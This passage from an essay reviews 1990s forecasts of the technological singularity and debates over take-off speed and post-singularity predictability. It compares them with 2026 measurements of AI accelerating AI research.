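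Bostrom's figures describe the speed needed to run a mind, while modern AI uses the most computation in training. The two can be compared by totaling a brain's operations over thirty years, or about a billion seconds. The total is about 10^23 at Moravec's rate and about 2.5 × 10^26 at Bostrom's unrounded upper rate. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs passed the upper total in 2025. Running a trained model can take surprisingly little computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion of its connections for each fragment of a word. At 50 fragments a second, it performs about 4 × 10^12 operations a second, a small fraction of Moravec's estimate. The model could not do everything a person can, so this doesn't prove Moravec wrong, but it suggests that the brain's speed is a loose guide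 to what a useful mind requires.

Vinge had been more cautious about this in 1993. He thought writing the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware became substantially more powerful than a brain. If Moravec's figure is about right, then Vinge was about right too, since GPT-3 came fifteen years after Blue Gene/L.

### The other dates

Vinge gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty. Minsky gave no date in his 1994 essay. The other writers' dates ranged from a day in 2006 to the middle of the century.

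| Writer | Wording or date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open |
| Hillis, 1995 | "very soon — in our lifetimes" | Open |
| Clemmensen, quoted by Broderick | "before 1 May, 2006" | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "within the first third of the next century" | Open |
| Broderick, 1998 | "Around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020" | 2020 has passed, 2050 is open |
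| Yudkowsky, 1998 | "Singularity 2005", as a target | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Between 2005 and 2030, as a guess | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | A machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Machines at the human level by 2029 | Open |

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when machines would equal people, while Vinge and Bostrom estimated when machines would surpass them. The AI systems of late 2026 did well in mathematics but still failed at much ordinary professional work, so they were not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

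Broderick's sentence, from the 1998 exchange over Vinge's singularity, reports the opinion of "a number of scientists", so it is only partly his own forecast. As worded, the forecast in Hillis (1996), *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, the online version of his 1995 chapter, can't be proved wrong until the people he was addressing have died. Hillis turned 70 in 2026.

Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" printed on T-shirts, and explained in the same 1998 exchange that 2005 was the year he was aiming for. His own guess was the same as Vinge's, but he later narrowed it. In *When Singularity?*, a message to the Extropians' list, Smigrodzki (2002) reported finding in the archives that Yudkowsky had put the event between 2008 and 2025 in January 2001. That forecast has now failed, but the broader one it replaced could still come true.

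Smigrodzki had been looking because he thought the prediction of 2006 was Yudkowsky's. It was Clemmensen's. His 1996 paper gave no year, and he added the ten-year limit afterwards. In January 2002 Clemmensen called the date arbitrary and a guess, "but it is not completely ridiculous". He took comfort that, as far as he could tell, everyone who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier.

In the 1996 paper, Clemmensen reasoned that his superintelligence would need only an hour to discover whatever humanity could discover in five years, so if it was achievable soon, research in every other field was a waste of resources. He did not recommend stopping all other research, because that would be disruptive. A government that had followed his logic would have given up a decade of medical research without getting a superintelligence in return.

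Some dates were not meant as serious estimates. Broderick reports that Vinge told his San Diego audience in 1995 about a "2014 Club" of enthusiasts and gave the day as 13 May. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge put the singularity in the twenty-third century because he needed civilisation to last long enough for a plot. He apologised in the afterword for such slow progress.

### Do such dates deserve trust?

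Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined past forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They dated each one by the year in which its author seemed to think AI would have reached an even chance of arriving. Experts disagreed widely with each other, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from old forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two common jokes about AI forecasts. They found evidence that people tend to put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are writing, but no evidence that forecasters place it just before their own deaths.

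Their result is a good reason to ignore a forecaster's credentials, but it is less useful for judging a particular argument, because reducing each forecast to one year discards the reasoning and the range. The middle of Vinge's range is 24 or 25 years after he wrote, so he fits the pattern, although his range extended to 37 years. Bostrom's limit was 35 years away, Kurzweil's date was 30 and Moravec's was about 40. One list of singularity dates gives 2004 as Bostrom's prediction, but that was his earliest date for a supercomputer to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

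Repeated forecasts that something is twenty years away are suspicious mainly when the same person keeps postponing the date. Moravec was unusually candid in recording how his own forecasts changed.

| When | His estimate of the brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
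| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | About 2030, for $1,000 |

In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec still thought engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and the brain in ten years. His colleagues considered him a pessimist for thinking there was a gap at all. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that researchers lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs.

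Moravec postponed the date in his first decade of forecasting, mostly because the huge public project he had assumed never happened. From the mid-1980s he kept the date close to 2030, even as his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, because computers were getting cheaper faster than he had expected. That is a better record than the general pattern would suggest, and he achieved it by forecasting hardware, for which he had decades of measurements, while nobody had anything similar for software.

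Surveys of researchers have been less steady. When Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, the typical answer gave human-level AI an even chance by some time between 2040 and 2050. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined answer put an even chance at 2060. They asked again a year later and got 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year can't be very reliable, however much the forecasters know about AI. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much closer, some to 2027 or 2028, which is early enough to fit both Vinge's and Bostrom's predictions.

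## A sudden jump or a gradual surge?

In his 1993 paper, Vinge expected that once the first superhuman mind existed, the world would change faster than in any earlier technical revolution, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He wondered what might happen a month or two after that, or even a day or two. He later called this a hard take-off, in which machines go from the human level to far beyond it within hours or months. In a soft take-off, the same change takes many years, perhaps a century.

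In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson collected replies to Vinge from thirteen people. Max More and Hanson made the most detailed objections to Vinge's timing.

### More's surge

More found two assumptions in Vinge's account. One was that human-level AI would lead almost automatically to superintelligence. The other was that the whole world would change within days or weeks once anything smarter than people existed.

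More had no doubt that engineers would build a machine with human-level intelligence, or that they could then speed it up. But he argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would have a person's limited imagination and ability to follow long chains of reasoning, and it would need help from slower minds. A handful of such machines would make little difference, and even millions working together would bring fast improvements but not a break with the past. More also asked why these machines should find a way to raise intelligence when cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not. A community of scientists can divide up a problem instead of thinking faster. He thought huge gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

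Amdahl's law, which Hillis's critics had used against his parallel computer, shows how much the waiting matters. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, an infinitely fast thinker would finish it only ten times sooner. A tenfold speedup is still large, and a fast mind could choose problems that need less waiting, such as AI research, whose experiments run on computers. More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker, because programmers routinely change a program and see within hours whether it works better, while cognitive scientists can't change a few connections in a colleague's brain and do the same.

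More argued that change would not come overnight, because a superintelligence would need funds and partners and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. Unless nanotechnology and robotics were already mature, building anything would take time. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work. He thought a merger of people and machines was the likeliest route to superintelligence, and that the change would spread faster that way. Even so, he wrote, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

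A surge could still be a singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires greater-than-human minds but no particular speed. Max More disputed the idea that people would get so little warning.

### Getting smarter one percent at a time

Hanson criticized the proposed mechanism. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again, and that they assume each redesign is as hard as the last. The following numbers, which are not Hanson's, illustrate how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the first gain takes a month, and every gain lets the engineer work 1 percent faster. About 70 gains would double its intelligence.

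| Each redesign is | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as the last | 51 months | 25 months | 13 months | 12 months in total |
| 1 percent harder | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months each |
| 2 percent harder | 100 months | 200 months | 398 months | Longer and longer |

In the top row, each step takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before. Infinitely many steps would therefore take only 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months, and the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in under eight and a half years. If each step is 1 percent harder than the last, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every step takes a month. If each is 2 percent harder, intelligence still rises for ever, but almost in a straight line. Tiny differences in difficulty therefore determine whether growth explodes or slows down, and nobody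 knows how to measure them in advance.

Hanson thought improvements usually get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of another year eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice along a power law. If, for example, each doubling of total output cuts the time per item by a fifth, and the first item takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.

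These parallels are loose, since a student can't redesign a brain. The closest was chip design, where engineers had used computers for decades to make better computers without speeding up Moore's law. Hanson's explanation was that as engineers got smarter, their tasks got harder. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chipmaking was therefore close to the middle row of the table, because rising effort roughly balanced rising difficulty.

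### How fast could an economy grow?

Hanson also doubted that cleverer minds would keep speeding up the economy. A one-time fall in the cost of thinking would lower the cost of whatever depends on it only once. An economy growing at 3 percent a year might jump by a fifth and then return to 3 percent growth. He accepted that growth may speed up as the world economy gets larger, but this would have been happening for thousands of years, and the historical trend gives no reason to expect a sudden break.

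The argument continued that September on the Extropians' email list, in posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that it had hardly sped up in the last century, even though computers had become vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter. Once they did more of it than human brains, the ability to solve problems might grow as fast as computing power.

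Hanson answered that this might mean the world economy doubling every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge. Growth at that rate would still make the world very strange, and people living through it might not care whether economists called it a surge. The economy would grow 32-fold in a decade, whereas in the 1990s it took roughly twenty years to double.

Yudkowsky's argument had no such limit. He supposed that computers took over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the faster machines complete the next in one year and the one after that in six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved, and that doubling the number of computer researchers would hardly halve the time to the next doubling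 of speed. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, added that this feedback loop was already running, since each generation of chips helps people design the next. He understood why growth would be exponential but saw no reason for it to be explosive.

Yudkowsky replied that the example was only an illustration, and a pessimistic one, because it left out minds that were better as well as faster. He also claimed that, with a brain's worth of computing power and something like a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

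### Friction, nanotechnology and mobile phones

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, argued that "a simple resistive term" can always stop a curve from going to infinity. Equipment fails, power supplies break down and envious outsiders interfere. But a small resistive term can remove the infinity and still leave the growth nearly as sudden. If dx/dt = x² and x starts at 1, x reaches infinity at time 1. Adding a small resistive term gives dx/dt = x² − x³/1,000, and x levels off at 1,000. However, x still takes 0.9 units of time to grow from 1 to 10 and then only 0.1 to grow from 10 to 500.

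Vinge accepted the point about infinity but did not think the new minds would depend on everyone else for long, since they could soon build their own infrastructure.

Nanotechnology would make that much easier, and Bostrom thought that nanotechnology and superintelligence would each lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make computers more powerful than a brain, and he guessed that neural networks or simulated evolution could supply the software within perhaps a few years. His fallback was uploading human minds. Nanotechnology alone would not be enough, because people would need years to design the complicated things it could build. If Bostrom was right, the slow physical world that More described would delay a superintelligence only until it had better tools. But Bostrom did not say how many experiments it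 would need to get those tools, and More expected the delay to come from experiments.

Sandberg asked how far one group could get ahead of the rest. Advanced projects need specialists in so many fields that a small group can't lead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy. Useful inventions also spread. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a yuppie's teddy bear, and by 1998 a sizeable share owned one. Even with nuclear weapons, the United States had not been able to stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg acknowledged that gaps would widen if new technologies appeared faster than old ones spread.

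Vinge answered that new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. That is believable for software, which a company can replace overnight, but less so for power stations.

### Vinge's bets

Vinge still based his expectation of rapid change on his analogy with evolution, in which faster ways of testing ideas bring faster progress. The analogy implies that progress would speed up, but not by how much, since it would hold whether machines were ten times or a million times as fast as people. Hanson eventually gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and was unwilling to defend them.

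On 15 September 1998 Vinge told Finney and colleagues how he would bet, though he called betting foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard take-off, spread across large numbers of small networked processors. Next came no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with Metaman, the idea that people and their machines are merging into one global organism. He expected Metaman to bring a very gentle take-off, and mentioned someone at a 1982 AI conference who thought it had already happened centuries ago.

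His runner-up was a future governed by Murphy's Counterpoint, the half-serious law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. In this future, the Y2K problem was only the first famous example of large systems going wrong in countless small ways, and by 2050 analysts would be explaining why failure had been obvious all along.

Language models follow a somewhat similar law. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them cuts their error at predicting text by roughly the same modest fraction. But these cuts turned programs that became incoherent after a few sentences into programs that can carry out research tasks. Progress can look slow on one measure and explosive on another, so Vinge left a serious gap by not saying what he meant by effectiveness.

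Although Vinge expected a hard take-off, he hoped for a soft one, which he thought would be far safer. He considered a hard take-off during an arms race one of the few really deadly developments. In his scenario, two countries each believe that whoever first builds a superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race, both take very big risks. He thought this could cause human extinction.

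### When AI joined the research

In 1998 both sides were guessing about machines that did not exist. By 2026 AI systems were helping to improve AI, so researchers could measure how much faster the work went. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI and was sure that faster growth in computing power had not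 caused it.

Anthropic's employees thought AI helped them much more than that. In informal polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but More would have expected a gap of this kind between one person's speed and a whole organisation's. If both figures were exact, Amdahl's law would imply that about 45 percent of the work had not sped up at all with AI.

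The doubling shows that AI can already speed up its own development, which is more than Hanson's examples suggested. It does not yet show a runaway, because one fast year could also be one of Hanson's one-time jumps. We can tell which it is by seeing whether the pace doubles again. METR found no sign of a serious obstacle in the next twelve months, but was not confident about this.

Outsiders can't easily check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see one step up and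 otherwise no change of pace. The case for acceleration depends on models that only insiders have used. METR's measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best.

AI has helped unevenly with research at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of those to write the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) cautions that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. The researchers who handled the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September,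 credited every central idea to people. Some of them said they had developed ideas for its November successor in conversation with the AI.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes two things that could slow AI's self-improvement. As agents take over the easy tasks, the hard ones fill more of the researchers' time, and a shortage of computing power could limit how many experiments they run. The second limit is similar to More's point about experiments, except that here the experiments would be waiting for computers in a data centre.

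The machines did worse when they had to direct their own research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents took on questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and gave it scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Each agent had six days and $3,000, and spent less than half the money. They ran hundreds of experiments but kept pursuing approaches that led nowhere. A faster version would probably have reached the same dead ends sooner, which is what More meant when he wrote that speed needs better ideas behind it.

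Vinge and More both wrote as if the question of speed would arise once a machine reached the human level. In practice, AI began to speed up research while it was still failing at much of that work. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* had likewise predicted that automation would not arrive as one recognisable event. So far the change has started gradually, as More expected, though it could still become steep later, as Benford's curve does.

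### Faster research, slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the clearest modern version of More's argument about institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can transform society and still be "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are.

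Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risk to patients. Max More would have agreed, and he expected such delays to slow progress fairly dependably. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether people could safely shorten these delays, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

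The Covid-19 vaccines suggest that people can shorten testing and manufacturing considerably. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time. But a new vaccine had usually taken about ten years, and governments shortened the wait by paying for production before the results were in and letting trial stages overlap.

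## Can anything be known about what comes after?

Vinge doubted that anyone could know what would follow the singularity. In his 1993 paper he described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable much sooner. Vinge called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their old models at that point.

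His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People forecast human affairs by assuming that human beings, with familiar wants and abilities, will go on making the important decisions.
2. After the singularity, far more intelligent beings will make them.
3. No creature can understand one that is far more intelligent than itself.
4. Forecasts that reach past the singularity are therefore worthless.

Vinge supported the third step by comparing people to goldfish. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He added that he was still more inclined than most people to think nobody could see past the singularity.

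The fourth step does not follow from the third, because people can predict things they don't understand. Someone who plays the best chess program cannot guess its next move but knows that the program will win.

### Thirteen replies

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did: Benford, the novelist David Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Minsky, Good, Moravec, Drexler and Stent were among the 21 who did not, so Vinge never had to answer several of the people whose ideas he had used. Hanson did not invite Hillis or Vita-More.

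Vinge replied to each comment. Anyone could then join a debate on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Yudkowsky posted a parody of the King James Bible there, which Finney and colleagues include among the selected messages. The parody fairly describes the debate, in that each prophet sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge the mathematician sees models break down, and Hanson the economist sees a revolution that will proceed "at a rapid but knowable pace".

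### Several meanings of one word

Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things. Sandberg had separately found three meanings, which Broderick reported in his comment.

| Name | Whose | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Verticality | Bostrom | Technology starts to develop extremely fast |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom | Someone creates a superhuman artificial intelligence |
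| Unpredictability | Bostrom | Nobody can predict anything past a certain point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics |
| Transcension | Sandberg | People turn into something completely different and unknowable |
| Inflexion Point | Sandberg | Progress reaches its greatest speed and begins to slow |
| Wall, or Prediction Horizon | Sandberg | Events become too strange for people to predict or understand |

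Bostrom's Unpredictability is almost the same as Sandberg's Wall, but the other meanings can easily hold without one another. Bostrom imagined that superintelligent machines arrived and technology advanced very quickly, but people turned out to have forecast the results quite well. He asked whether Vinge would then say that there had been no singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. An Inflexion Point doesn't require a superhuman mind. Sandberg (2013), in *Models of Technological Singularity*, cites an estimate that progress in physics was centred on 1925, so physics may already have had its singularity in that sense.

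Sandberg also describes a market model by Kay Hammacher that gives "prediction horizon" an exact meaning. Price and supply keep adjusting to each other, and under some conditions they become chaotic, so any small error in a forecaster's data grows exponentially. If the error doubles every year and the forecaster can tolerate an error 100 times the original, the forecast is useful for log₂(100), or about 6.6 years. Measuring everything ten times more accurately would add only about 3.3 years. This kind of horizon stays about the same distance ahead as time passes, like the limit of a couple of weeks on weather forecasts. Vinge's wall was fixed at a particular event, so it got closer every year.

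Bostrom thought Unpredictability should not be part of the definition. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another, and trying to make it go well is pointless. He found that the idea created "a mental block". In July 1998 a member of the Extropians' list had doubted whether "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about a superintelligence. Sandberg compared such remarks to the way believers end a discussion by saying that something is the will of God. Hanson wrote that Vinge's fans regularly scolded people for trying to look further, and begged Vinge to scold the fans instead.

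Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that in a soft take-off doing so would be a matter of life and death.

### Limits from physics and mathematics

Nielsen began by arguing that forecasters know something useful if they can rule out some futures or show that one is more likely than another. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

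He thought physics ruled out quite a lot. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so a superintelligence can almost certainly do neither. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People may therefore discover more limits on future machines by thinking harder about physics they already know.

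Nielsen's mathematical example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its output can be found by working through the gates in order. In the succinct version, the circuit is given as a short set of rules for generating it. A page of rules can describe 2^100 gates, and a computer that worked through a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years to finish. Mathematicians have proved that for any program that solves the problem on an ordinary computer, the running time grows exponentially in some cases. Nielsen wrote that they had proved the same for quantum computers, which was an overstatement, though most experts expected it to be true.

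These limits are real, but we can learn little from them about what people most want to know. Because of the speed of light, a superintelligence would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star, but we can't infer from this whether there would still be farms or parliaments. Nielsen conceded this and was unsure whether anyone could say much about future institutions. But he did refute Vinge's one-time suggestion that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure its success.

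Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over everything people care about. He argued that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to dominate the Earth, yet neither has displaced the other. If the machines wanted something that people hardly use, much of human life might remain as predictable as before. Vinge liked this comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, although second- and third-rate superhumans might still have to stay on Earth with humans.

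### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom was willing to predict more. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so he rejected Vinge's suggestion that the universe looks empty because advanced civilisations are too weird for us to interact with. He also thought that if several independent agents competed after the singularity, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour.

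His most ambitious idea was the "track hypothesis":

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will have the technology to arrange the world to suit those values.
3. Only a few values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold at the time.
4. Each value has its own ideal arrangement of matter, which Bostrom called an attractor.
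5. Once events are on the track towards one attractor, they will continue until they reach it.

If this is right, a forecaster would only need to know what the makers of a superhuman mind wanted, and wouldn't have to understand the mind itself.

Bostrom acknowledged that even someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted the greatest possible amount of pleasure might be unable to calculate what the universe would then look like, and would have no idea how such pleasure felt. He also assumed that the machine's makers would succeed in giving it the values they intended.

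Similar values can also lead a superintelligence to very different end states. A superintelligence that maximised total happiness would fill space with as many happy minds as it could support. One that maximised average happiness might stop at a single ecstatic mind. Two people could agree about nearly everything for years without discovering which of these they preferred. The forecaster would have to know the makers' values much more precisely than most people know their own.

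Clemmensen had made a related objection to Hanson in July. He thought one of Hanson's papers about life after the singularity was well reasoned but began from unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be organised and what would motivate it. The assumptions in Bostrom's hypothesis are at least easy to see, and if it is right, people can try to choose the track.

### Would anyone be able to explain it to us?

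Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison because it puts all minds on a single scale, where no creature can understand one well above it. He thought the important step in recent evolution was general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express almost anything and systems that can express only a few things. On this view, a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot understand anything abstract, and it would also fail to understand a much stupider species that could talk. People can already think abstractly, so Hanson saw little reason why someone could not explain a new kind of mind to them. He noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious study.

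Chess has since provided a small test. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game in 2017, plays far better than any human. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind searched its neural network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human play, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players is a very small sample, and chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules. Still, people who could not have beaten the program learned from it, as Hanson would have expected.

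Sullivan made a stronger argument from the theory of computation. With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can. He compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to that between a computer with little memory and one with a lot. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that superhuman minds would differ from ours in that way. He proposed that all undamaged people and all other thinking beings can comprehend the same things, but admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

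Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this "flat wrong". He imagined a process that needs a machine with at least 10^18 states. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, so it could follow any small piece of the process but never represent the whole. A person could also follow the steps without understanding them, as a dog might if trained to move the symbols around. Someone working by hand at one step a second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of a brain running at Moravec's estimated speed, and might finish with no idea what the brain had been thinking about.

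Yudkowsky was right about this. Hillis's evolved sorting programs, which he could read but not explain, were a much smaller example. Universal computation guarantees that a person can check each step, given time, but not that the steps have a summary short enough to grasp. This is a weaker objection to Hanson's claim, which was only that people could understand the general nature of such minds.

Yudkowsky thought people would also face what he called a simplicity barrier. They usually imagine the future by changing something in the present world, while a superintelligence could rebuild the world from nothing. He proposed a strict test, which was that any argument about life after the singularity must be explainable to an AI that starts with no assumptions. The claim that people will still have jobs fails this test, because people work for reasons that depend on scarcity and evolved desires.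 Even economics might fail if nothing were scarce or if only one agent existed. Still, Yudkowsky thought he might bet that the behaviour visible to humans would follow a few simple rules rather than look chaotic.

Finney argued that prediction does not require understanding. A butterfly knows nothing about people, but it has a working model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, so it avoids people, and this serves it quite well. Lice and cockroaches have done even better. People might likewise get a few important things right about minds whose thoughts they could not follow at all.

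This comparison is flawed because evolution had millions of years to fit butterflies' models to a world full of large animals. Such models can fail badly when something is new. Moths circle electric lamps, and a hedgehog rolls into a ball in front of a lorry just as it does in front of a fox. People would meet the first superintelligence with no earlier encounters to learn from.

### What Vinge gave up

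Under this pressure Vinge reduced his position to the milder claim that technology might plausibly create superhuman intelligence if progress continued for some years, and that the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He found this very credible, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim.

Hanson found the new wording hard to object to, but by 16 September he had decided that "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

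McCluskey wanted to rename the singularity. He thought a mathematical word encouraged people to expect a sudden vertical jump instead of an S-curve, and he suggested "the transcendence". Vinge liked it, but worried that it sounded religious.

Others preferred to talk about a horizon. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that people who improved their own minds would also see further ahead, so they would never reach the singularity. Chislenko liked the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on who is looking, and thought most people had already reached theirs.

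On 19 September Vinge accepted that someone who became superhuman would see the change as a horizon. He kept "singularity" because "horizon" made the change sound like earlier ones, to which ordinary minds had been able to adapt, and suggested that the same person would be there before and after. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, the change is so large that the word "enhanced" hardly fits. Processes in the computer systems of the day were fluid, and Vinge wondered what would happen to the idea of a self if some of them were as powerful as a human mind.

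The weaker claim still fits the word "singularity", which Vinge had borrowed partly from general relativity, where he took it to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. Forecasts that assume human decision-makers would fail once people no longer made the decisions, even if someone could devise better forecasts. The opaque wall is more like a black hole's horizon, which hides the inside from view, than its singularity, where the equations break down. Vinge had good reasons to expect the usual models to break down, but only an intuition that nobody could ever see beyond that point.

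The weaker claim also has to distinguish the singularity from earlier upheavals. A hunter of 20,000 years ago could not have predicted banks, but a baby from that time, brought up today, would presumably learn to use one. If a modern baby could learn to live in the world after the singularity in the same way, the singularity would be one more upheaval, though perhaps the largest. Vinge needed a change too great for any unaltered human mind to learn, so the weaker claim again depends on the comparison with a goldfish.

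Vinge thought nobody could know what would come after the singularity, but he described it rather well. With his replies he included a short essay written for the 1996 British science fiction convention. In it he imagined a network of billions of minds that worked like bacteria, which exchange genes across a wide range of types, and businesses, which merge and break up. In both cases the losers' knowledge can survive. The minds would join into one enormous self to solve a hard problem, then separate into souls of perhaps human size. Sullivan replied that Silicon Valley's companies already behaved much like this and that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, so by that standard the singularity had already happened.

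Porter suggested speculating more methodically by listing every question on which the scenarios differ and building a grid with an axis for each. The empty cells would be futures nobody had considered. Ten questions with two answers each would give 1,024 cells. The grid sorts the possibilities but does not show which one will happen. On 20 September, Porter announced that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

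### How novelists got around the wall

In his novels, Vinge avoids showing what, by his own theory, he cannot imagine. The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) miss the singularity because they are travelling into the future inside "bobbles", spheres in which no time passes. They come out to find the Earth empty. The few hundred people left argue about whether everyone else died in a war, fell to an alien attack or became something greater. Those who entered their bobbles latest own the most advanced machines. Vinge could use these characters to describe the years just before the singularity while leaving the event itself a mystery.

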